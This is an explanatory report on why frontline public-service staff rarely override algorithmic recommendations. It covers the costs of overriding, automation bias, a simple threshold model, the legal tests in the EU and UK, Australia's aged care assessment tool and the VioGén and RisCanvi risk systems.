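# Overriding algorithmic recommendations in public services: how pressure, paperwork and workload deter frontline staff

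## What an override is and what it costs a member of staff

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which report of child neglect leads to a visit, or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some of these algorithms are sets of fixed rules and others are models trained on past cases. Most produce a recommendation, which may be a score, a category or an action, and a caseworker, assessor, police officer or judge then makes the decision. An override is a decision by one of these frontline staff that differs from the recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override.

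Accepting a recommendation usually takes a click, while overriding one can require a longer look at the file, a form and a conversation with a manager. The staff member may also be blamed if the case later goes wrong. This extra time, paperwork and personal risk make up the override cost. They can be enough to make human review of an algorithm fail, even where staff are competent and the rules give them the final decision.

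### One case, from data entry to decision

Dana, an invented claimant, receives a housing benefit and works irregular shifts in a warehouse. At her yearly review, a caseworker, Tom, copies figures from her payslips and bank statements into the agency's system, including a £600 deposit that he files under "other income". The algorithm uses these entries to calculate a 78% chance that the agency has overpaid Dana. Any score above 70% produces a recommendation to suspend payment and investigate. Tom sees the score and the recommendation on his screen and decides whether to follow the recommendation.

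*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into much the same steps, using a jobseeker as its example (Poland's jobseeker profiling system worked in a similar way). Recorded features of a person lead to a prediction, the prediction leads to a recommended treatment, and an official chooses the treatment the person gets. The paper's diagram also includes everything about the person that the recorded features leave out. In Dana's case, they leave out that the £600 was a loan from her sister, which the agency's rules don't count as income. Tom knows about the loan because Dana told him on the phone.

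He can correct the entry and let the algorithm produce a new score. The new recommendation will probably be right, so he will have nothing to override. He can also hold the case and ask for a letter from the sister, or keep paying Dana against the recommendation. Only the last of these three choices adds to the override rate.

Staff can also depart from a recommendation less honestly, by entering whatever data will produce the result they want. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a child welfare agency where caseworkers fill in a mental health assessment and an algorithm uses the answers to recommend a level of foster care. Half of the 20 participants said that new caseworkers learn from colleagues how to game the assessment. An agency like that could record almost no overrides even if its staff departed from the algorithm every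 week.

If Tom overrides a recommendation, his agency requires a reason code and a written paragraph, but it requires nothing if he accepts. This is a one-sided justification rule, and a UK Home Office tool for immigration cases has one too. Tom's agency also requires supervisor approval, so his manager must agree before the override takes effect.

### Why agencies keep a human decision at all

Dana's loan illustrates the most common reason for an override, which is that people have circumstances the system has no field to record. Drawing on earlier work by Alkhatib and Bernstein, Saxena and Guha (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that an official can think about a new kind of case and adapt on the spot, whereas an algorithm keeps getting it wrong until someone supplies new data.

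Rambjer (2025), of Uppsala University, notes that most public-sector algorithms only make recommendations, and that legal rules in the EU and the US require people to keep discretion. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. These rules have little force if the person only confirms what is on the screen. Meaningful human review therefore requires someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the result.

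Agencies also hope that staff will catch the algorithm's errors, but the evidence is mixed. The best-known encouraging case comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. According to a study summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the screeners sent for investigation was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. A narrower gap doesn't by itself prove that more of the individual decisions were right. The same review cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where stepping in was most useful.

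*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is harsher, citing several experiments in which people typically made the wrong choice about when to depart from an algorithm. It adds that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, mostly for the worse. If this is right in general, making overrides easy is not a benefit. The effect of overrides probably varies by setting, particularly with whether staff have information that the algorithm lacks, as Tom does.

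### Lipsky and the shortage of time

Public employees faced the pressures on Tom long before his software existed. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence in how they do so, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. In his account, they have too few resources, including time and information for making decisions. They often work under threat or challenge, and their goals are vague or contradict each other.

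Lipsky claimed that people in this position develop simplifications and routines that let them decide quickly. Big-city judges with tens of thousands of cases a year set bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background, because clearing the docket has become everyone's main aim. He saw such routines as the only way to get the work done, not as a sign of laziness or bad character, and thought they also eased the worry about whether each decision was good enough. He built his theory from other people's studies and measured nothing himself, but later research on algorithms in public services relies heavily on his paper and the book that followed, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*.

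High caseloads also lead to shortcuts in child welfare assessments, before the algorithm makes a recommendation. Fourteen of the 20 participants in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* said that a proper assessment requires interviews with several people, but that high caseloads leave time to interview only the foster parents. The recommendation is then based on an incomplete assessment. Saxena and Guha, who spent two years observing a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers did extra "repair work" to fix what the algorithms had disrupted, with no extra time to do it.

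A recommendation is a very convenient routine for staff because it gives them a shortcut that the agency has supplied and approved. Before, they had to invent their own.

### Automation bias and override cost

Tom might accept the recommendation to suspend Dana's payment for two different reasons. He may have trusted the score and stopped thinking about the loan. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and it is a problem with Tom's judgement. Or he may know that the recommendation is wrong but accept it anyway, because he has thirty more reviews to finish and the override form takes ten minutes. This is override cost, which comes from how the organisation arranges the work. Training Tom to be more sceptical might help with the bias, but it won't make the form any quicker to complete.

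Automation bias occurs even when overriding takes no extra work and brings no pressure from managers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food assistance rules. A control group of 31 answered unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and could disagree without filling in a form or facing a manager. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. This is close to a planted-error test, in which staff receive test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to see how many they catch. On the questions used for this comparison, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most people could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about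 two-thirds. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, and the correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was stood at 0.04.

This does not happen everywhere. In an experiment with 1,592 members of the American public and a group of West Point cadets, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

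Workload is the one factor that belongs to both explanations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure may have increased overreliance on decision aids. A research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not fix it. A heavy caseload therefore makes Tom less likely to notice the error, and less willing to spend time on it if he does.

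Even plain inattention may arise partly because checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. The researchers conclude that people roughly weigh whether checking is worth the effort.

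### A simple model of the choice

That choice fits in one line. Staff override when

p × v > t + d + r

where p is the chance that the override is right, v is the value that the staff member places on correcting the error, t is the extra checking time, d is the paperwork (d for documentation) and r is the added personal risk. It is convenient to count everything in minutes. Then v is the amount of working time Tom would give up to put a wrong decision right, and r is the amount he would give up to avoid the trouble an override might bring him.

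The figures here are illustrative and come from no agency. Say v is 60 minutes, checking takes 12, the form takes 10 and Tom fears no trouble. The costs add up to 22 minutes, and 22 divided by 60 is just under 0.37, so Tom must be about 37% sure that the recommendation is wrong before he acts. Without the form he needs to be only 20% sure. Other values move the line a long way:

| Situation | v | t | d | r | Tom overrides if he is |
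|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 60 | 12 | 0 | 0 | more than 20% sure |
| Form | 60 | 12 | 10 | 0 | more than 37% sure |
| Form, complicated file | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | more than 67% sure |
| Form, some fear of blame | 60 | 12 | 10 | 20 | more than 70% sure |
| Form, exhausted caseworker | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 | never |

In the last row, Tom is willing to give 20 minutes to a correction that takes 22, so he accepts the recommendation even when he is certain that it is wrong. Dana's stake enters the calculation only through v, which is Tom's valuation, whether he is having a good afternoon or a bad one.

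The order of these burdens matters too. Once Tom has spent the 12 minutes checking, only the form and the risk still weigh against the override. With v back at 60, he then needs to be only 17% sure. So a short form rarely stops someone who has already found an error and cares about it. It does more harm earlier, when Tom has only a faint suspicion and the thought of the form keeps him from opening the bank statements.

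The model has an obvious gap because it counts no loss from a wrong override beyond the effort of making it. At 25% certainty, three out of four overrides would be mistakes, so the 20% threshold is the point at which overriding becomes worthwhile for Tom, not the point at which an agency should want him to do it. If Tom also counts a loss of 60 minutes whenever his override turns out wrong, the thresholds become 60% without the form and 68% with it. The form then raises the threshold by 8 points instead of 17.

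In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) treat personal risk as a loss that falls only on someone who departs from the recommendation and proves to be wrong. In their example, a judge deciding on bail considers jailing a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one equally bad, and so should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. If the judge also faces a personal penalty, as large as either of those losses, for releasing a dangerous defendant against the algorithm's advice, the limit drops to 33%. The judge would then jail a defendant with a 40% risk instead of releasing them. This result is theoretical and does not draw on data from real courts.

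*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the idea that effort alone can lead people to accept a recommendation. In its model, a rational person accepts the machine's answer unless their own accuracy exceeds the machine's by more than the effort of working alone divided by what is at stake. For Tom, the effort is 12 minutes and the stake is 60 minutes, so the margin is 20 percentage points. Even without bias or false beliefs, he would accept a recommendation with a 65% chance of being right when his own work on the file would be right 80% of the time.

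They then had 180 people classify distorted photographs under time pressure with an AI's suggestions. Those paid a flat reward for correct answers accepted the suggestion without trying the task themselves about 50% of the time. Another group could earn a bonus for solving a picture correctly on their own when the AI had low confidence. They accepted the suggestion without trying about 20% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% on the pictures where people tend to beat the AI, but by only one point overall. The participants were online workers paid small sums, so the results may not apply to benefits office staff. But the advice was equally good in both groups, and changing the payment was enough to change how often people took it.

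Based on the model, anyone setting up or inspecting an override procedure would first check whether staff have the authority to change the result, because saving them time doesn't help if they can't. The override rate would come next, because most agencies can get it from records they already hold. They would then look at the paperwork, the time staff have for each case, supervision, and who is blamed when a decision turns out badly. They would redesign the procedure last, once they know which burden on staff is largest.

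## Do staff have the power to change the result?

Tom was able to override the recommendation, though doing so was difficult. Some agencies don't give staff that power. To find out whether staff can change a result, an inspector can take one decision, such as suspending a housing benefit, and check separately what the law, the staff manual and the software allow a caseworker to change.

An inspector should look in the law for the provision that names the decision-maker, which may let that person weigh the whole case or tie them to fixed criteria. The manual can allow less discretion than the law, and staff often learn of a change from an email or a training slide before it reaches the manual, so the inspector should read those too. The quickest way to check the software is to sit beside a caseworker and ask them to change the result in a test case. The inspector can then see whether the caseworker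 can change the result itself or only the answers that produced it. The inspector should also find out whether the person who can change the result is the one who met the claimant.

If the law gives staff discretion but the manual forbids them to use it, the agency may be acting unlawfully, because courts in countries such as the UK and Australia generally don't let a public body rule out every exception in advance. If the law and the manual allow an override but the software has no button for it, staff will probably work around this by changing the data, as the foster care caseworkers did. Software can also offer an override that nobody may lawfully use, which is roughly what happened in Australian aged care.

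### Legal tests in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency that wants to automate decisions fully will usually need such a law.

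Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could seat someone at the end of the process to click "confirm" and then claim that the article didn't apply. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, under which a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. If Tom's agency barred him from departing from the recommendation, Dana's suspension would be solely automated, however long he had spent on her file.

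The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A human signature later in the process may therefore not be enough for a public body to escape Article 22. It is less clear how far the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the court was worried about people losing protection when two organisations split those tasks.

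Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits count as high-risk, although a tool that only carries out rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. As passed, the Act applied both articles to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should check the amended text for the date that applies.

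The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act also lets organisations automate more significant decisions than before, provided that they tell the person affected and let them give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for a tool that assesses care needs.

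No deadline or page limit for an override form appears in any of these laws.

### How an Australian assessment becomes a funding level

Support at Home, the Australian government's programme of care for older people living in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025 and has eight ongoing levels of funding. The tool that assigns people to these levels grew out of a royal commission, which in 2021 recommended replacing two assessment programmes with a single process. In December 2024 the government awarded outside organisations five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion to carry out the assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

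An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached. Officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that assessors do about 24% by phone (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic). Within the questionnaire, assessors use one or more of 11 clinically validated tools, including scales for depression and incontinence.

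The algorithm then works in three steps, according to documents that Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It first identifies what the person can and can't do. Next it considers how well the person's needs are already met, so two people who can't shower alone may get different results if one has a daughter who helps every morning. Finally it adds "compounding factors", which are complications that make someone's situation harder than that of people with similar abilities and help. The output is a home support level or a finding that the person doesn't qualify for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

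An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services and set the level, then makes the formal decision. Under the Aged Care Act, delegates must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025. But the rules don't contain the whole calculation, so an assessor couldn't work out every level by hand from the rules alone. In an October 2025 email, an official noted that they set out the first two steps but omit the regression equations that give each complication its weight in the third.

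Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes, which the algorithm doesn't use. Dana's loan would have gone in one of these boxes. Officials told the senators that the notes were still useful because the assessor uses them afterwards to write a support plan. The notes may well improve the plan, but they can't affect how much money is available for it.

### What assessors could override from November 2025

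On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started, the department released a new version of the assessment manual. It let assessors override only recommendations for certain short-term pathways and for residential care. They had to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support, both in Support at Home and in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, an older scheme for people who need less help. In its prepared answers, the department also ruled out an exception for First Nations people and instead referred assessors to the culturally appropriate tools in the questionnaire.

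| What the assessor wants to do | Allowed from 1 November 2025? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Move someone from home support level 3 to level 4 | No | Accept the result |
| Recommend restorative, end-of-life or transition care | Yes | Override and give a reason |
| Recommend residential care without ongoing home support | Yes | Override and give a reason |
| Correct an error after the decision | Yes | A delegate asks for a correction within 42 days |

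The software was more permissive than the manual. According to a prepared answer in the department's released documents, if an assessor overrides a classification, the system prompts for a reason. The same document states that the function is only for the permitted pathways. So it seems an assessor could still have typed in a reason and moved someone from level 3 to level 4, which the department believed the law didn't allow. An inspector who looked only at the screen would have concluded that assessors had the power to override the level.

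The department also planned to monitor overrides regularly from 1 November. It would raise any that didn't fit the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, and it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Nothing in the documents suggests that an organisation lost money over an override. Still, the department pays these organisations, and an assessor who hears that it is monitoring overrides may become wary of making even permitted ones.

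Many assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. Early departmental guidance had promised them an override function, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Assessors had one in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had meant it to include assessors' notes and adjustments. Officials told senators that the government had removed the function in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The assessors' manual therefore did not reflect the decision until more than a year later, on the last possible day.

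### Whether anyone had tested the algorithm without an override

The department's main reassurance to assessors was that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. A consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data. Its report, which is among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing documents, supports the 2025 arrangement much less than the size of the trial might suggest.

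Taylor Fry checked whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, but it didn't review the model. It advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money. It also treated the possibility that a human would still make the final decision as an important limit on its opinion. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that human.

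The consultants also found that fewer than 3% of participants (at most about 660 people) completed each of three clinical scales, one for depression and two for incontinence. This is probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests mattered. A large dataset can therefore contain little information about people with less common problems, who are also the people for whom an assessor might most want an override.

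Critics say the algorithm had no trial at all before the rollout, which Liao reports emerged at a Senate estimates hearing. Both sides can be right, because trying out the questions on thousands of people, as the department did, is different from letting the finished algorithm set levels and checking whether they suited the people who got them. The department has also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm, but those took place before the new Act and before the override was removed.

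### What the delegate still decides

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if the delegate couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, the official in charge of home support operations, replied that the delegate checked whether assessors had filled in the tool properly. According to The Medical Republic, she said the assessor decided to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers accurately described the person, but the algorithm's output was not the assessor's decision.

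Checking the assessor's answers is useful. If an assessor records that a man can climb stairs when he can't, a careful delegate may catch the mistake. But the delegate can do nothing if every answer is accurate and the algorithm still gives too low a level. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, who asked for more support and was given less after the assessment. If the assessor had entered everything correctly, the delegate's only lawful choice was to approve the lower level.

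European law doesn't apply here, but the case shows how its test works. An assessor spends up to three hours with someone, a delegate reads the file, and neither may change the level that the answers produce. Under the 2018 guidelines, the level would probably be a solely automated decision, even though a human decides the answers. A European government could still use such a system if it passed a law with suitable safeguards, but it couldn't rely on the delegate's signature to show that the decision wasn't solely automated.

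Officials at the hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the delegates were checking the results or just signing them off.

### What the review figures leave out

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department for a review. The department told the Senate hearing that it had registered about 800 requests since 1 November 2025. It had finished 181 reviews, and 24 of them (13%) had led to a different decision.

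Liao reports a later total of 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. Reviewers confirmed the original decision in 92 cases and varied it or set it aside in 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 of the finalised requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

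The success rate depends on which requests are counted. The 132 changed decisions are 22% of all finalised requests, but 59% of the 224 requests in which a reviewer either confirmed or changed the decision.

But neither percentage measures how often the algorithm is wrong. It could be wrong in 2% of cases or in 20% and still produce these figures. People choose whether to ask for a review, and those who ask are presumably more likely than others to have a bad result. Many others with a bad result won't ask, because they are ill or confused, or grateful to have got anything after waiting for months. People who got more than they needed have no reason to complain, so the figures provide almost no information about errors in that direction. If assessors carried on at the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 assessments a year, 989 requests in seven months would come from fewer than one in a hundred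 of the people assessed.

The outcome of a review is hard to interpret too. A reviewer may change a decision because the assessor ticked the wrong box or new medical evidence has arrived, in which case the algorithm may have worked as intended. If the rules bind the reviewer as tightly as they bind the delegate, confirming a level shows only that the calculation followed the rules. The sixfold rise in requests is a better warning sign, though the publicity and the change of programme may explain some of it.

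### The department's case and the critics' case

The department had a serious reason for wanting less discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official there, told the senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. These figures don't adjust for age or illness, but it would be surprising if health differences alone explained a gap that wide.

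Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they can't find a local provider or can't afford their own contribution. The department also argues that because funding is limited, a higher level for one person leaves less for others, and it sees a standard calculation as the fair way to share the money. It reads section 81-10 of the rules, which sets the criteria for each level, as not allowing a different answer.

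Critics reply that a standard calculation can treat people alike and still get their needs wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples are evidence that errors happen, but not of how common they are, because they are not a random sample and providers earn more when their clients get higher levels. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can worsen quickly.

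Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds the statistical objection that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. That can happen, but errors in different directions can also cancel out, and many assessments don't use all 11 tools. It is harder to answer the article's other point, that no studies have compared the algorithm's results with the services people went on to need.

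Much of this dispute is about what counts as a wrong result. The department considers a level correct if the assessor entered accurate answers and the algorithm applied the criteria, while an assessor considers it correct if it pays for the care the person needs. An override makes sense only under the assessor's definition, which may be why the two sides misunderstand each other so often.

### Changes since June 2026

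The government has responded to the criticism in small steps. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The pathway does not help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

A software change followed on 29 June. Until then, an assessment locked as soon as the assessor finalised it, even if someone then noticed a mistake. Delegates can now send an assessment back for changes before they decide, and they see both the original and new results, as The Medical Republic explained in *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the change a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiency.

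Eagar's criticism seems fair, although the change does fix a real problem with data errors. Because the change lets assessors reopen the answers, there is a risk that one who thinks the level is too low, but can't change it, will describe the person's mobility as slightly worse to see whether that raises the level. No evidence has emerged that assessors do this. If they did, the department's records would contain a corrected assessment and no override, and the false answers would go into the data it uses to improve the algorithm.

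On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore overrides. In *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Greens described it as a joint effort with the Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the agency had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a reassessment.

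Labor, the governing party, opposed the bill. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, instead promised a new form of human oversight, which the government would develop over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, and a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there. A petition is weak evidence of what happened in parliament, but the bill had clearly not become law by late October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

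The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published that finding on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand welfare debts that people often didn't owe. One recommendation was to give people plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

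The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the equations were readable, but the Ombudsman was concerned that the public hadn't been able to read them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

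MND Australia had warned in April that the investigation might examine complaints but not the algorithm itself, and to some extent that happened. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the error rate remains unknown.

The report's main recommendation is a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate's bill would give this power to the assessor instead of the delegate, who may never have met the person. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. In the version Liao describes, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

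In November a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee had set 24 November as the reporting date for its inquiry (*Support at Home Program*). The committee's recommendations don't bind the government.

The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. Because the Act leaves the criteria and procedures to the rules, the government may be able to amend the rules to create a real power to override, without the Senate's bill. When the route opens, an inspector can repeat the earlier check by finding the provision that lets someone set a different level,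 finding the manual page that tells staff when to use it, and watching a delegate do it on a test case.

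## How often staff override, and what the rate shows

Australian officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged the aged care algorithm's result. An agency whose staff do have the power to change a result should be able to produce that number from its own records. The override rate takes little work to calculate, but it is easy to get wrong. Supporters and critics of an algorithm both like to quote it, though even a correct rate is weaker evidence than it looks.

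### What to count

The override rate is the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the first recommendation the staff member saw. It counts only cases in which staff received a recommendation and had the power to change it.

The count should use the first recommendation so that it includes cases like Dana's. If Tom corrects the £600 entry, a count that uses only the latest recommendation will miss the change. An agency should list these cases separately as corrections, since most of them will be honest. It should also list the overrides that staff requested and managers refused, because the final decision in those cases matches the algorithm's recommendation even though the caseworker disagreed with it.

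Mistakes in the denominator usually lower the override rate. The denominator should exclude cases that the algorithm never scored and results that staff aren't allowed to change. Home support levels in Australia are one such result, so an override rate of zero there would reflect the rules rather than staff judgement.

A single rate can also obscure which recommendations staff override. Suppose Tom's agency carries out 10,000 reviews in a year, and the algorithm recommends suspending payment in 1,000 of them and continuing it in 9,000. If staff override only 100 of the suspensions, the overall rate is 1%, even though they rejected 10% of the recommendations to suspend payment. Harsher and more lenient overrides should therefore have separate rates, each calculated as a share of the recommendations that staff could have overridden in that direction.

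The agency should then compare offices. If one office overrides 8% of recommendations and another overrides 0.5%, and their claimants are similar, the gap probably comes from managers, training or local habit. To measure the effect of caseload, it is better to compare each caseworker's quiet and busy weeks than quiet and busy offices, because a busy office may also get harder cases. Rates for individual staff are mostly noise over short periods. For example, a caseworker who overrides at the staff average of 1% has a 67% chance of overriding none in 40 cases.

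### Hidden overrides

Gaming the answers, as the foster care caseworkers learned to do, amounts to a hidden override, and a single tick can be enough. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to rate prisoners' risks, includes a short questionnaire on violence inside prison. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, explains the scoring. A convicted prisoner starts at −3, a history of violence adds 3 and a lack of money adds 2, for a total of 2. A high rating needs 5 points, so this prisoner is rated low risk. A drug or alcohol problem would add 3 points and make the rating high, so a staff member who distrusted the low rating could tick that box on thin evidence. There is no sign that Catalan staff do this, but the override rate wouldn't count it if they did.

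To find hidden overrides, in which staff change their answers to get a different recommendation, an agency needs to keep every version of the answers and the time of each change. It can then pick out the cases in which someone changed an answer after seeing the recommendation and got a different one. Someone still has to read a sample of these files, because the log doesn't show whether the new answer was an honest correction or made up to change the recommendation.

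Experienced staff may not even leave a record of changed answers, because they know which answers produce which result and can enter them the first time. In Tom's agency, where a score above 70% leads to a suspension, this might show up as many cases at 68% or 69% and very few at 71%. Having a second assessor interview some of the same people without seeing the first answers would provide better evidence but cost more.

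An auditor can also run the stored answers through the algorithm again and compare the results with the stored ratings. When Dribia Data Research did this for RisCanvi, between 0.3% and 8% of ratings didn't match, depending on the type of risk and the version of the questionnaire. The auditors couldn't tell whether the software or the data caused the mismatches, and they didn't attribute them to staff. A check like this can find open overrides that nobody logged, but not hidden ones, where staff altered the answers, because those answers produce the stored rating.

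### VioGén: 95% acceptance

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for rating the risk that a woman's current or former partner will attack her again. Police enter information about the case, and a formula turns it into a risk level. The officer then chooses protection measures for that level, ranging from occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

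That makes the override rate about 5%. Officials gave the same 95% figure a decade later, in a New York Times investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour barely changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number, and a breakdown by year would show which.

The best-known audit of VioGén took place without the ministry's cooperation. Eticas, an organisation that investigates the effects of algorithms, offered several times from 2018 to audit the system internally, confidentially and for free. According to Eticas (2024), the officials in charge welcomed the idea, but no internal audit followed. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. The auditors interviewed women who had been through the system and tried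 to reverse-engineer its behaviour.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén, and only 35% knew their risk score. The second figure matters for overrides because a woman who doesn't know her score can't tell an officer that it looks too low. But interviews with women can't show why an officer left a score unchanged, and outside auditors can't inspect the files in which officers made that choice. The psychologist Juan José López-Ossorio, who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, declined to give AlgorithmWatch VioGén's exact formula.

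The 95% figure doesn't support Eticas's conclusion that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, though they may be. Careful officers who checked every score would also accept 95% of them if 95% were right. In reply, López-Ossorio told ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgement. Their trust doesn't settle the question either, since they might trust the tool because it works or because they have stopped checking.

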